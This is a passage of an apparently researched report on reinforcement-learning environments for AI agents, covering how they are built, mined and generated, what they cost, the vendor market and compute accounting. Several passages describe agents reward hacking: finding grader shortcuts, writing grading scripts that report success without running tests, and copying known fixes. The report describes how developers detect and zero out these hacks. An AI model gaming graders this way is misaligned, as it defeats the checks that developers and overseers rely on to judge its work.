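4. A dedicated "hack agent" searches for remaining shortcuts. The team fixes whatever it finds and repeats the search until the agent no longer succeeds in any environment.

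The last step uncovered many shortcuts the team had not seen during training. For office tasks, graders also check that the agent has not changed unrelated files or database records, and the team tests the graders with solutions that only look correct.

Checking continues during training. An agent compares the rollouts of many coding tasks and sets the reward of any confirmed hack to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the main run. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could mean up to 500 confirmed hacks per step, plus any that the auditors missed.

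Large developers have said little publicly about what share of tasks they discard. Xiaomi repairs faulty tests and leaky environments, so the number of tasks it discards would understate how many were defective. Audits of public collections give some idea of how common defects are. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, and on at least 25% in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding environments. Having a model write new tests does not reliably fix this, since 61.9% of such tests in the same audit wrongly rejected the known correct solution.

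### What uneven quality does to a count

A raw count of environments overstates the input when many of them are defective or artificial. Suppose a developer reports 1,000 environments, half of them synthetic and each worth 0.71 of a real one (κ = 0.71). Together, the 1,000 are worth about 855 real environments. If a quarter of each half have graders so poor that the model learns nothing useful in those environments, the total falls to about 640. With He and colleagues' exponent of 0.41 for environments, the reducible part of the loss would be about 20% higher than with 1,000 real environments that all had sound graders.

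It is hard to know how much less an environment should count when its grader is bad. Some leaky test suites are still useful, given Zhang's results, but an environment with an easily repeated shortcut can be worse than no environment at all.

Duplicates can inflate a total even more. In the mathematics experiments, He and colleagues' generator produced 2,048 environments, but only 256 remained after the team merged those with the same tools, data structure, behaviour and grader. A developer that counted the raw output would have reported eight times as many.

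## How environments are made

Developers get training environments in four main ways. People build them by hand, software turns public records of past work into tasks, models write them from scratch, and companies convert their own work. Language models now do much of the building, even for website replicas that programmers used to write. This has made environments cheap to produce, but many are broken, too easy or too similar to each other.

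### Building by hand

Developers copying a website or an office program first reproduce its interface. Environment companies hire programmers overseas to do this for sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The replica also needs believable data, such as restaurants and prices, and a way to restore the same starting state before every rollout. People who know the work write the tasks and graders. Others attempt the tasks, look for ways to cheat and send faulty tasks back for repair.

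One founder told Barber and Denain that task writers need domain knowledge and prompting skill more than a background in machine learning. Another said that finding experts was not especially hard, but that managing them and checking their work was hard. For example, a contractor might secretly use a language model to write the tasks.

This route takes a lot of labour. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a vendor reports 2.5 million hours of expert time in one quarter, equivalent to about 5,000 full-time workers. The vendor has an incentive to report a large figure, but even a fraction of those hours would require a substantial workforce.

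Coding agents now do some of the programming. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a report on agents that operate computers, describes a coding agent that writes a replica of an application and improves it over several rounds of human review. The first version usually has buttons that do nothing and actions that leave the data inconsistent. The process produced six detailed replicas, including an email program, a calendar and a marketplace.

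Teams that accept less depth or less human review produce many more environments. For *Weblica* (2026), Claude Code generated 2,560 training websites with 44,227 tasks, but the sites have no server and save data such as a shopping cart only in the browser. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 244 real sites without programming each one by hand and used a separate program to check every copy.

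A developer can also make many environments from a few hand-checked systems. In *MintAct* (2026), people checked simulated phone and desktop systems and their core apps, and coding agents then made 3,348 variants with about 16,300 tasks. Because the variants start from the same few systems, they probably add less variety than 3,348 independently built environments would.

### Mining existing software work

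GitHub, the largest public site for storing code, contains millions of records that already resemble tasks. An issue describes a bug, and a pull request proposes a change to fix it, often with new tests. The issue can serve as the prompt, the change as a known solution and the tests as the grader.

According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek collected millions of issues with their pull requests, then used simple rules and a language model to keep only those with a reasonable description, a related fix and a test. An agent running on the DeepSeek-V3.2 model then tried to install the right packages for each repository and run its tests.

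The team kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. The first condition shows that the tests detect the bug, and the second ensures that an agent can repair it without breaking anything else the tests cover. Tens of thousands of environments met both conditions, at most a few percent of the records the team started with. They cover languages including Python, Java and Go.

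*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures for a similar process. The researchers started with about 572,000 pull requests in Python projects and obtained 45,320 working environments. After they removed tasks that were unsolvable or too easy, about 9,000 environments remained, or 1.6% of the original pull requests.

A working environment may still be useless. In one example, the issue asks for a check of a code version's full identifier, but the test uses only the first seven characters. In another, the issue names the file and the exact text to change, which leaves the agent almost nothing to work out. A second agent also reads the test logs, because an agent that writes a grading script can make it report success without running the tests.

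Getting old software to run is still difficult. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested this on 54 repositories and research projects. Its multi-agent system built 43.5 of them on average, while the coding tools Codex and Claude Code built 23.5 with matched models. Developers can nearly double the number built by organising the agents differently, without using a better model.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how MiniMax makes several tasks from each record by adding further bugs to a repository, merging neighbouring changes into one longer task, and reversing the task so that the agent must write a test that detects the bug. These methods add tasks without adding repositories. Even the original records overlap considerably, since Fu and colleagues' 45,320 environments come from about 12,800 repositories, roughly 3.5 per repository.

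Mining also works best where people leave behind both a request and a way to check the result. MiniMax extended mining to questions with an accepted answer on the programming forum Stack Overflow. An agent turns each question into a command-line task, builds a machine for it and writes the missing tests. Expense reports are harder to mine because companies rarely publish them and they don't come with tests.

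### Having models write everything

For work without such public records, DeepSeek had an agent create the environment, the tasks and the graders. The process has five steps:

1. The agent receives a category, such as travel planning, along with a command line and a search tool. It generates data or finds it on the internet, and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for that category, such as a function that lists all the hotels in a city.
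3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a checker together. The solution can call the tools and do calculations but cannot read the database directly, so it shows that the tools are sufficient. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises one or the other.
4. It makes the task harder in stages and updates the solution and checker each time. If the tools are no longer sufficient, it writes more.
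5. DeepSeek-V3.2 trains on the finished tasks, and the team keeps those it solves at least once in 100 attempts.

This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. One task is the trip from Hangzhou mentioned earlier, which runs from 1 to 3 October 2025. The agent must choose a city, a hotel, two restaurants and an attraction for each day, without repeating any of them. On the second day, the rules are looser for cheaper hotels. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, the two meals together must cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0 and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan.

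If a city has 20 hotels, 30 restaurants and 10 attractions, there are 20 × 30 × 29 × 10 = 174,000 possible plans for the second day in that city. The agent has to look up prices and ratings with its tools before it can rule any of them out. A program can check a finished plan using only the details of one hotel, two restaurants and one attraction for that day, plus simple tests for repeats and locations. Tasks of this kind are useful for training because they are hard to solve but easy to grade.

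This difference also lets a model write tasks that it usually fails. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wrote the tasks but solved only 12% of a sample of 50 on its first attempt, while the best of the other models tested solved 62%. A model solving a task starts with only the prompt and the tools, but when writing one it can revise its solution until the checker accepts it. That solution can be a program that goes through every hotel in turn.

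The final filter is necessary even though every task comes with a working solution, because the writer may not notice that the prompt omits a condition the checker enforces. But the filter also discards some valid but very hard tasks. A task with a 2% pass rate has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while one with a 0.2% pass rate has an 18% chance.

### Two open generators

DeepSeek did not release its generator, but two other groups have published theirs. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the AWM collection discussed earlier. A model starts with the names of 100 popular websites, invents 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks that users might want done in each. It then designs a database that can support those tasks, fills it with sample data, writes the tools and finally writes the checks. If any code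 fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

The average AWM environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, and GPT-5 wrote 100 of them for about $57. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs by hand and found that 44% came from unusual inputs that the code did not handle. The models classified 14% and 11.5% of the tasks as impossible because of bugs. In EnvScaler, another synthetic collection, they classified about half the tasks as impossible. Yet EnvScaler produced a better model than AWM in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so these reviews may be a poor guide to an environment's value for training.

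Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, divides the work between two agents, which its *General Agent* (May 2026) calls the synthesizer and the solver. The synthesizer picks a new domain, such as a day spa, and writes a database, tools, a simple task, a solution and a checker. Software confirms that the checker rejects the initial database and accepts it after the solution has run.

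The solver then attempts the task 20 times. If it succeeds at least 80% of the time, the synthesizer moves on to a harder version with a target success rate of 60–80%, and continues through five levels to a target of 0–20%. To make the task harder, the synthesizer can add conditions, enlarge the database, include useless tools or put spelling mistakes in the request.

At the hardest level of the day spa environment, a pregnant customer asks for a gentle massage. The database lists a "Prenatal Massage" with medium pressure and a couples massage with light pressure. GLM-5.1, which wrote the tasks, usually books the prenatal massage because of its name and solves this task only 22% of the time.

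| | DeepSeek | Agent World Model | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written first | Data | Tasks | Database design and tools |
| Source of data | Internet or model | Model | Model |
| Final test | Solved at least once in 100 attempts | Code runs, with some errors allowed | Pass rate near target in 20 attempts |
| Environments | 1,827 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Tasks | 4,417 | 10,000 | 4,504 |

The choice of test strongly affects how hard the surviving tasks are. A task that the testing model solves 12% of the time would almost certainly pass DeepSeek's test. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) requires one success in eight attempts, so the same task would pass 64% of the time. *Agent-World* requires two successes in five, so it would pass only 11% of the time. Strict tests remove more faulty tasks but also many of the hard ones.

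The strength of the model used to test tasks also matters. Prime Intellect used GPT-5-mini, which solved 25% of the tasks at the hardest level. GLM-5.1 solved 79% of those hardest tasks, so most of the collection is already too easy to teach it much. Prime Intellect therefore plans to start from the hardest level and test new tasks against a stronger model.

### Converting a company's own work

A developer can also train a model on the work its own staff do. MiniMax wrote in its announcement of M2.5 that it had turned most of the company's tasks and workspaces into training environments. It did not explain how, but for each task it would have to restore the files and data as they were when the work began, write down the request and find a way to score other attempts.

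Scoring is probably the hardest part of making environments outside programming, since a sales report may have many good versions. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes ways to score generated office tasks. For most spreadsheets, a program recalculates the formulas and compares the values with a reference. Models grade reports and slides against detailed criteria. Senior professionals in finance, law and the social sciences also helped MiniMax set standards and build the data.

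It is unclear how many environments MiniMax made from its internal work. Read literally, the announcement puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. But the company also mined GitHub on a large scale and reported more than 200,000 coding environments, so the total very likely includes those.

Internal work is real, with vague requests and untidy files, and competitors cannot buy it. However, one company does only certain kinds of work, and thousands of its tasks may involve the same few repositories and databases. Other companies can draw on a wider range of work. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can build tasks from its users' data, and that software companies such as Salesforce know their own products' unusual cases best.

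### What limits the supply

Quality control limits every route because even a working environment may reward the wrong thing. In what may be an example, Prime Intellect's write-up describes a day-spa task with a $195 budget and a rule against seeing the same therapist twice, but the prompt it prints gives a $200 budget and does not mention therapists. If the checker enforces the stricter version, an agent that spends $198 would fail despite doing what the customer asked. The automatic test would not detect the problem, since a solution costing $190 passes either way.

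Using a separate writer for the checks may catch some of these faults. In Xie, Du and colleagues' *CoworkEnv* (2026), one model writes the request and the records for a family of safety tasks, and another writes the checks without seeing the first one's working. Software then feeds the grader three invented rollouts. One that meets every condition must get full marks, an empty one must get zero for completion, and one with a forbidden action must get zero for safety. Passing these tests shows that the grader applies its conditions correctly, but the conditions themselves could still be wrong.

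Expert time is a constraint mainly for replicas and for tasks that need professional judgement. Models can more easily reduce the expert time each task needs than replace the experts. At MiniMax, for example, engineers write templates for app-building tasks with realistic combinations of software and requirements, and a model turns each template into many specific requests. The experts then improve or drop templates that lead to poor results.

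The number of distinct worlds is harder to increase. Models can write any number of databases, but they tend to return to familiar subjects, so Wang and colleagues had to remove near-duplicates and cap the most common categories. Zhou and colleagues instead started from real tool definitions, which gave them about 422 environments, and *Agent-World* also drew its topics from product documents. Both methods add variety from outside the model, but the number of existing tool definitions and product documents limits how much they can add.

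Some environments are also impractical to write as programs. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives search engines as an example and proposes using a language model to simulate the environment. The model reads each action and writes what the agent would see next. This method can simulate almost any setting, but the simulation can contradict itself. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same tasks and tools. On the tool-use test BFCL-v3, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 after training in their programmed environments and 52.5 after training with GPT-5 as the simulator. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 2.5 points.

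### Better models as builders

The ability of models limited environment synthesis more in the past. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues wrote their 400 puzzle environments by hand because leading models made too many mistakes. A year later, models were writing environments such as shops, calendars and spas, with thousands of lines of code. This contrast is only suggestive because the two kinds of environment make different demands, but Wang and colleagues also tested three models on the same task.

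| | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases that ran | 79% | 88% | 100% |
| Sample data that loaded | 97% | 88% | 100% |
| Environment code that ran | 77% | 87% | 99% |
| Bugs per environment | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Diversity (average distance) | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

An environment needs all three parts, so small differences between models add up. If failures at the three stages are independent, 59% of Qwen3.5's environments would run without any retries, compared with 68% for GPT-5 and 99% for Claude. The diversity of the environments barely differed between models and was slightly lower for Claude. A model that is better at building environments therefore wastes less work and makes fewer mistakes, but its environments are not necessarily more varied.

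This creates a feedback loop in which a developer uses its current model to build environments, trains the next model in them, and then uses that model to build harder ones. A stronger model can get more old repositories to run, write longer programs without errors, and solve harder tasks in the final test, so fewer valid tasks are lost. The loop also counteracts the problem, described earlier, that a model learns less from a fixed stock of tasks as it improves.

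DeepSeek has completed at least one turn of this loop, since its own models wrote the general tasks and set up the repositories used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. *Agent-World* also targets new tasks at the agent's weaknesses. After each round of training, the agent attempts newly written tasks. A second agent then studies the failures, lists the environments where the first agent did worst, and writes instructions for creating new tasks in them. But the model that builds the tasks does not improve between rounds, so *Agent-World* completes only part of the loop.

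Errors could also accumulate. If a model gets the refund rules wrong when it builds a simulated shop, the next model trained there would learn those rules and might build them into further shops. Real data, real software and human review can correct such mistakes, which is one reason to keep people involved even when a model can write all the code.

As models take over construction, part of the cost moves from wages to inference, the computation used to run a trained model. More than 1,000 copies of GLM-5.1 ran in parallel for several days on Prime Intellect's collection, with "barely any supervision". Testing each accepted task 20 times took about 90,000 attempts, not counting rejected versions, and the company then ran more than 200,000 more to measure difficulty. Making 100 attempts at each of DeepSeek's 4,417 tasks would come to about 440,000 attempts, about as many as 18 steps of Xiaomi's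 main training run used.

Selecting environments can account for a large part of the total cost of making them. Fu and colleagues spent $891,000 on construction and another $576,000 on sampling rollouts and choosing suitable tasks. This comes to about $20 for each working environment and $163 for each one kept.

Developers can use extra compute to build more environments as well as to train for longer. They do much of the building before the training run begins, sometimes with another company's model, so the number of operations used to train the final model does not show how much compute was used to build its environments.

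## The industry that builds and sells environments

AI laboratories build some of their environments themselves and buy others in a market that grew quickly in 2025. By late 2026, the sellers ranged from a start-up with nine employees to a $20 billion company with millions of registered experts. Most of the sellers' revenue still comes from a small group of laboratories, few of which disclose what they have bought.

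### Specialist start-ups

In January 2026, SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 startups selling environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees, only early-stage funding and one to three customers. Some built replicas of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, focused on software engineering.

Several start-ups have since specialised in one profession, including Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work. According to Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, its customers include four of the top five closed-source US laboratories. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, puts annualised revenue (the latest quarter scaled up to a year) in the mid-eight figures. If that means about $50 million, the company earns more than $5 million a year for each of its nine employees.

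Halluminate tests models on financial tasks to find their weaknesses, then builds environments that target those weaknesses. In one test task, an agent has to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. Wu estimates that the complexity of the company's environments must double every six to eight months for them to stay useful for training frontier models. Wu would benefit from repeat sales, but the estimate fits the fact that models tend to stop learning from tasks once they can solve them.

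Alterra Labs does similar work in medicine, using simulated patient cases in which a model decides which tests to order (Shao 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*). Clinicians judge the decisions, and the company turns their judgements into scoring criteria. Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations (Stanciuc 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms, including their code, support tickets and email (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

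Some investors in these sellers work for the buyers. Bespoke's backers include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Wu says individual researchers from the same three companies invested in Halluminate.

### Data-labelling firms

Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly data that people had written or labelled, and now they also sell environments. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a laboratory could hire. Scale AI, an older data-labelling company, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments.

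Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune in July 2026. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) describes a deal in which Mercor's experts write the tasks and scoring criteria, and Deeptune builds the copies of office software in which the tasks run. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) notes that an undisclosed part of the money went to buying employees' shares.

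| Company | What it simulates | Funding | Month in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeptune | Office software | $43 million | March | Lazarus |
| Patronus AI | Settings for stress-testing agents | $50 million | June | Stanciuc |
| Bespoke Labs | Whole firms | $40 million, including an earlier round | July | Dina |
| Halluminate | Financial work | $30 million | October | Shao |
| Plato | Office jobs such as accounting | $16 million | October | Stanciuc |
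| Alterra Labs | Medical work | $12.5 million | November | Shao |
| Mercor | Many kinds of professional work | $750 million | November | Riley |

The six specialists raised about $190 million between them, roughly a quarter of what Mercor raised in one round.

Mercor's co-founder Brendan Foody said that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (Weinberg and Hornstein) describes financial documents that show gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of the year, or about $1.2 billion annualised. Both figures can be right, because sales were growing fast and June was the last month of the half. Neither shows how much revenue came from environments, and gross revenue presumably includes money Mercor passes on to its contractors.

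About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. Mercor now wants to sell to ordinary businesses as well. For each one, it builds a benchmark based on that business's own standards, then trains a model to do better on it. Halluminate has no immediate plans to sell to anyone other than the laboratories.

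### In-house teams and software companies

Laboratories also employ their own staff to build environments. This saves them the seller's margin and keeps their training priorities confidential. In a field such as AI research, their own staff are also the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, while Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. SemiAnalysis suspects that Anthropic wants many competing suppliers to push prices down.

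Chinese laboratories seem to rely more on their own staff. Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, an account of visits to most of the leading ones, reports that they found the outside data industry relatively poor and that their researchers spend a good deal of time building environments. However, SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sells environments to the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to such environments contributed heavily to two of their models' abilities. The accounts do not necessarily conflict, since a laboratory can both build and buy environments.

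Software companies already have the applications that others must copy to build environments. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Other laboratories have formed partnerships with software companies, such as Anthropic with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain think it likely that the partners often help create environments or tasks, but the details are not public. Salesforce and Zoom also invested in Mercor's November round.

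Some software owners are less willing to help. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent. Google has limited how quickly outsiders can collect data from products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy.

Private records of past work have become valuable for the same reason. SemiAnalysis believes buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their code repositories. In October 2026, the AI training company micro1 said it would spend $1 billion on company data to build environments, more than five times what the six specialists in the table raised.

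### Open collections

Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is the main public alternative. In the talk *RL Environments at Scale*, Brown (2025) reported that the hub had hundreds of builders and hundreds of environments, including games, original tasks, benchmarks adapted for training and reconstructions of experiments from research papers. The company pays people to build some environments and manually reviews some submissions.

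Each environment on the Hub is a software package with a version number. A user names it in a command, and the training software installs it and starts the run. Brown's example, WikiSearch, gives a model tools for searching Wikipedia. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from about 55% to 89% on it, though Brown does not say whether the test questions were separate from the training questions.

Anyone can inspect an environment on the Hub, so researchers can check its grader or look for duplicates, which they cannot do with a commercial collection. But the Hub does not show which companies have trained models in its environments.

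### What environments and tasks cost

Most published prices come from Barber and Denain, whose interviews date from around the start of 2026, and from SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| One contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
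| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The tasks can cost more than the environment they run in. A $20,000 copy of a website with 200 tasks at $1,000 each costs $220,000, of which the copy is 9%. With a $300,000 copy of Slack, it would take more than 300 tasks at that price to exceed the cost of the software. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough for 300 to 500 such tasks.

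Generated environments are much cheaper. The coding environments that Fu and colleagues kept cost $163 each, slightly less than the cheapest tasks on the market, and the AWM environments that GPT-5 wrote cost less than a dollar each. Sellers charge more partly because their prices cover human work, including quality control, that the cheapest generated environments mostly do without.

The premium for exclusivity makes sense in a market with so few customers. A start-up that can sell the same environment to four or five laboratories gives up three or four sales if it promises it to only one, so it would need to charge about four or five times the normal price to earn as much.

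### How much laboratories spend

In September 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Later estimates are lower. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) put Anthropic's annual spending on coding and computer-use environments in the tens of millions of dollars in January, and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Growth at that rate from $50 million, for example, would bring it to $150–250 million. Wing is an investment firm that led a funding round for Bespoke Labs, so it had no obvious reason to understate the market's size.

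Interconnects mentions talk of more than $10 million for single environments at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and of total spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This is hearsay, but the total is consistent with Wing's projection.

OpenAI's budget provides another rough check. SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic does. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* cites an OpenAI forecast of $500 million for acquiring training data in one year. If both are right, and the forecast covers the same kinds of purchases, Anthropic's spending on environments was probably well below $1 billion. A leading US laboratory therefore most plausibly spends hundreds of millions of dollars on environments in 2026, excluding its own staff costs.

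That would be enough to supply a large training run. The 300-step run in the earlier example needed 235,000 tasks, which would cost $47 million to $470 million at $200 to $2,000 each. But a laboratory would get many of them more cheaply by generating them or mining public code.

Compute costs far more than environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. The Decoder reports that OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on model training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027. Spending $1 billion on environments would be about 3% of the $32 billion, and $200 million would be about 0.6%. These percentages divide estimates of Anthropic's environment spending by OpenAI's larger budget, so Anthropic's share could be higher.

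An environment can also remain useful after the year in which a laboratory buys it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, which at $20,000 each would cost $2 million per hundred. Laboratories pay for such copies once and reuse them to train later models, whereas every new training run needs more compute.

### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Mechanize, which sells environments and would benefit from higher prices, has argued that laboratories should pay much more for each task. Writing for the company in August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu predicted in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that within about a year laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models.

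Their calculation starts with the compute that a laboratory uses on one task:

500,000 tokens per rollout × 64 rollouts × $15 per million tokens = $480

The $15 price is what xAI then charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues treat this as the true cost of the compute because xAI could have sold the same capacity to customers. The group size of 64 rollouts comes from DeepSeek's training of R1. If a laboratory uses the task five times across its experiments and final training runs, the total is $2,400.

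The figure of 500,000 tokens per rollout was a forecast by Erdil and colleagues, who expected the average on frontier tasks to grow fivefold in a year from about 100,000 at the time. At 100,000 tokens per rollout, using a task five times cost $480 in total, so they considered it inefficient even then to pay much less than about $500 for a task.

Their main premise is that tasks and compute are complements, meaning that a shortage of one reduces the value of the other. Suppose one good task teaches a model as much as two cheap ones that cost $100 each, and training on any task takes $2,400 of compute. The two cheap tasks cost $5,000 including compute, so the laboratory should be willing to pay up to $2,600 for the good one, plus $2,400 for its compute. He et al. estimate that a synthetic task is worth a little over half a real one, which makes the two-to-one ratio plausible, although their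 estimate comes from small models and narrow kinds of work.

If compute costs only $240 per task, however, the two cheap tasks cost $680 and the good one is worth at most $440. The argument therefore depends heavily on compute per task, and $2,400 is probably too high for an average task. Grok 4's price includes a profit margin. If running the model costs a third of that price, the total falls to $800, unless the laboratory would otherwise have sold all that capacity. Many tasks also need fewer or shorter rollouts. Xiaomi used 16 rollouts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, which would cost $26 to $36 per use even at Grok 4's price.

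Laboratories may also be spending less on tasks than they would willingly pay. They can order more chips from an established industry, but the supply of good tasks is harder to expand. One founder told Barber and Denain that difficulty in scaling up production at the required quality limited revenue. The average task therefore seems more likely to cost a few hundred dollars, about a tenth of the prediction, with a minority costing thousands.

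The calculation also underestimates some costs. It includes the cost of generating rollouts but not the extra computation for updating the weights, and it assumes rollouts of 500,000 tokens, while agents that work for days will need much longer ones.

About halfway through the forecast period, Barber and Denain collected prices that reached $2,000 only at the top of the usual range. Erdil and colleagues also expected laboratories to move away from procedurally generated tasks, but at least DeepSeek and MiniMax still use programs and models to generate tasks on a large scale.

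At the prices given in the interviews, a task would cost 8% to 83% as much as $2,400 of compute. For laboratories as a whole, the proportion is 3% or less, partly because their compute spending includes pretraining and experiments that use no purchased tasks. Laboratories also get many tasks without paying market prices.

### Why purchases stay secret

Most sellers keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts, so outsiders cannot inspect them. When a contract is not exclusive, several laboratories may own the same environment. A start-up's total sales therefore do not show how many environments a given laboratory has, or how many of them rival laboratories also have.

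A laboratory's purchases can also reveal what it wants its next model to do. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, but after Meta absorbed most of the company, several other laboratories largely stopped using it. SemiAnalysis explains that these laboratories did not want Meta to learn which data they needed most.

Suppliers can also leak such information by accident. In March 2026, hackers took an estimated four terabytes from Mercor. According to Lazarus, the data included internal records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its systems for reinforcement learning.

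*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) states in its headline that the breach cost Mercor its business with Meta. But Foody claimed that every frontier laboratory had expanded its work with Mercor since then, and that every "Magnificent Seven" technology company except Tesla was a customer, which would include Meta. The customer list of even the best-known supplier is therefore uncertain.

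Sellers often do not know how a laboratory uses the environments they deliver. The main use is reinforcement learning. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But a laboratory can also collect successful rollouts and train a model to imitate them. This method needs only one good rollout per task and no large reinforcement-learning system, so laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer it. Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use between the two methods, and the founder thought the question would be "pretty hard to answer".

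The buyer also decides how many rollouts to run, which tasks to drop and which models to train. Laboratories keep records of old rollouts and may reuse them at other stages of training. A seller's invoices could therefore show that a laboratory bought 500 tasks in March, but not whether its next model was trained on all of them, 50 or none.

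## What compute counts and legal thresholds include and leave out

Several laws use a model's total training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Xiaomi has published enough about its largest model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, to show what goes into such a total. Reinforcement learning accounts for at most about 1% of the model's training compute, and no part of the calculation depends on the quality of the environments.

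### One training run in FLOP

MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters, but each token passes through only about 42 billion of them, called the active parameters. To read or generate a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which is about 2N FLOP for N active parameters. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, because the software repeats that calculation and then uses another 4N to work out how each parameter should change. For D training tokens, the total is about 6ND, the rule used in pretraining research.

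Reinforcement learning takes about 8N operations per token, because the model processes each token during the rollout and then trains on it. Xiaomi reports pretraining on 30 trillion tokens and using 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning run lasted 30 steps and produced about 750,000 rollouts in less than six days, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026).

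| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30 trillion | 2.5 × 10¹¹ (6N) | 7.6 × 10²⁴ |
| One step: rollouts | 2.7–3.7 billion | 8.4 × 10¹⁰ (2N) | 2.3–3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| One step: training | the same tokens | 2.5 × 10¹¹ (6N) | 6.8–9.3 × 10²⁰ |
| All 30 steps | 81–111 billion | 3.4 × 10¹¹ (8N) | 2.7–3.7 × 10²² |

One step thus takes about 10²¹ FLOP, and the whole run used less than 0.5% as much compute as pretraining. Over those steps, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

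Xiaomi also showed the run live on a public web page. On 17 September, 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news article, reported that the first 12 steps had used 25.1 billion tokens and cost $806,349. That is 2.1 billion tokens per step, which is below the range in Xiaomi's report. The two sources may count tokens differently, or the range may describe later steps. The first 12 steps cost about $67,000 each, and the remaining 18 cost about $101,000 each. Longer rollouts probably explain some of the increase, since Xiaomi found that the model used more tokens as it improved.

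The estimate also leaves out attention, in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because the 2N rule ignores it. Based on the published configuration, attention takes about 820,000 FLOP for every earlier token. Xiaomi's rollouts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so if each is one continuous text, attention increases the compute per token by roughly half to three-quarters. The table also omits the uniform groups of rollouts that the software discarded. If it discarded as many groups as it kept, the two corrections would bring the run's total to at most about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of pretraining compute.

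Every figure in the table would be the same if Xiaomi had replaced each task with one that had a more realistic repository and a stricter grader, as long as the rollouts stayed the same length. The figures would also be the same if Xiaomi had skipped its search for leaked solutions and the model had spent the run copying fixes from newer releases. The calculation also does not include the mix of tasks, which was about 68% coding and 12% general tool use.

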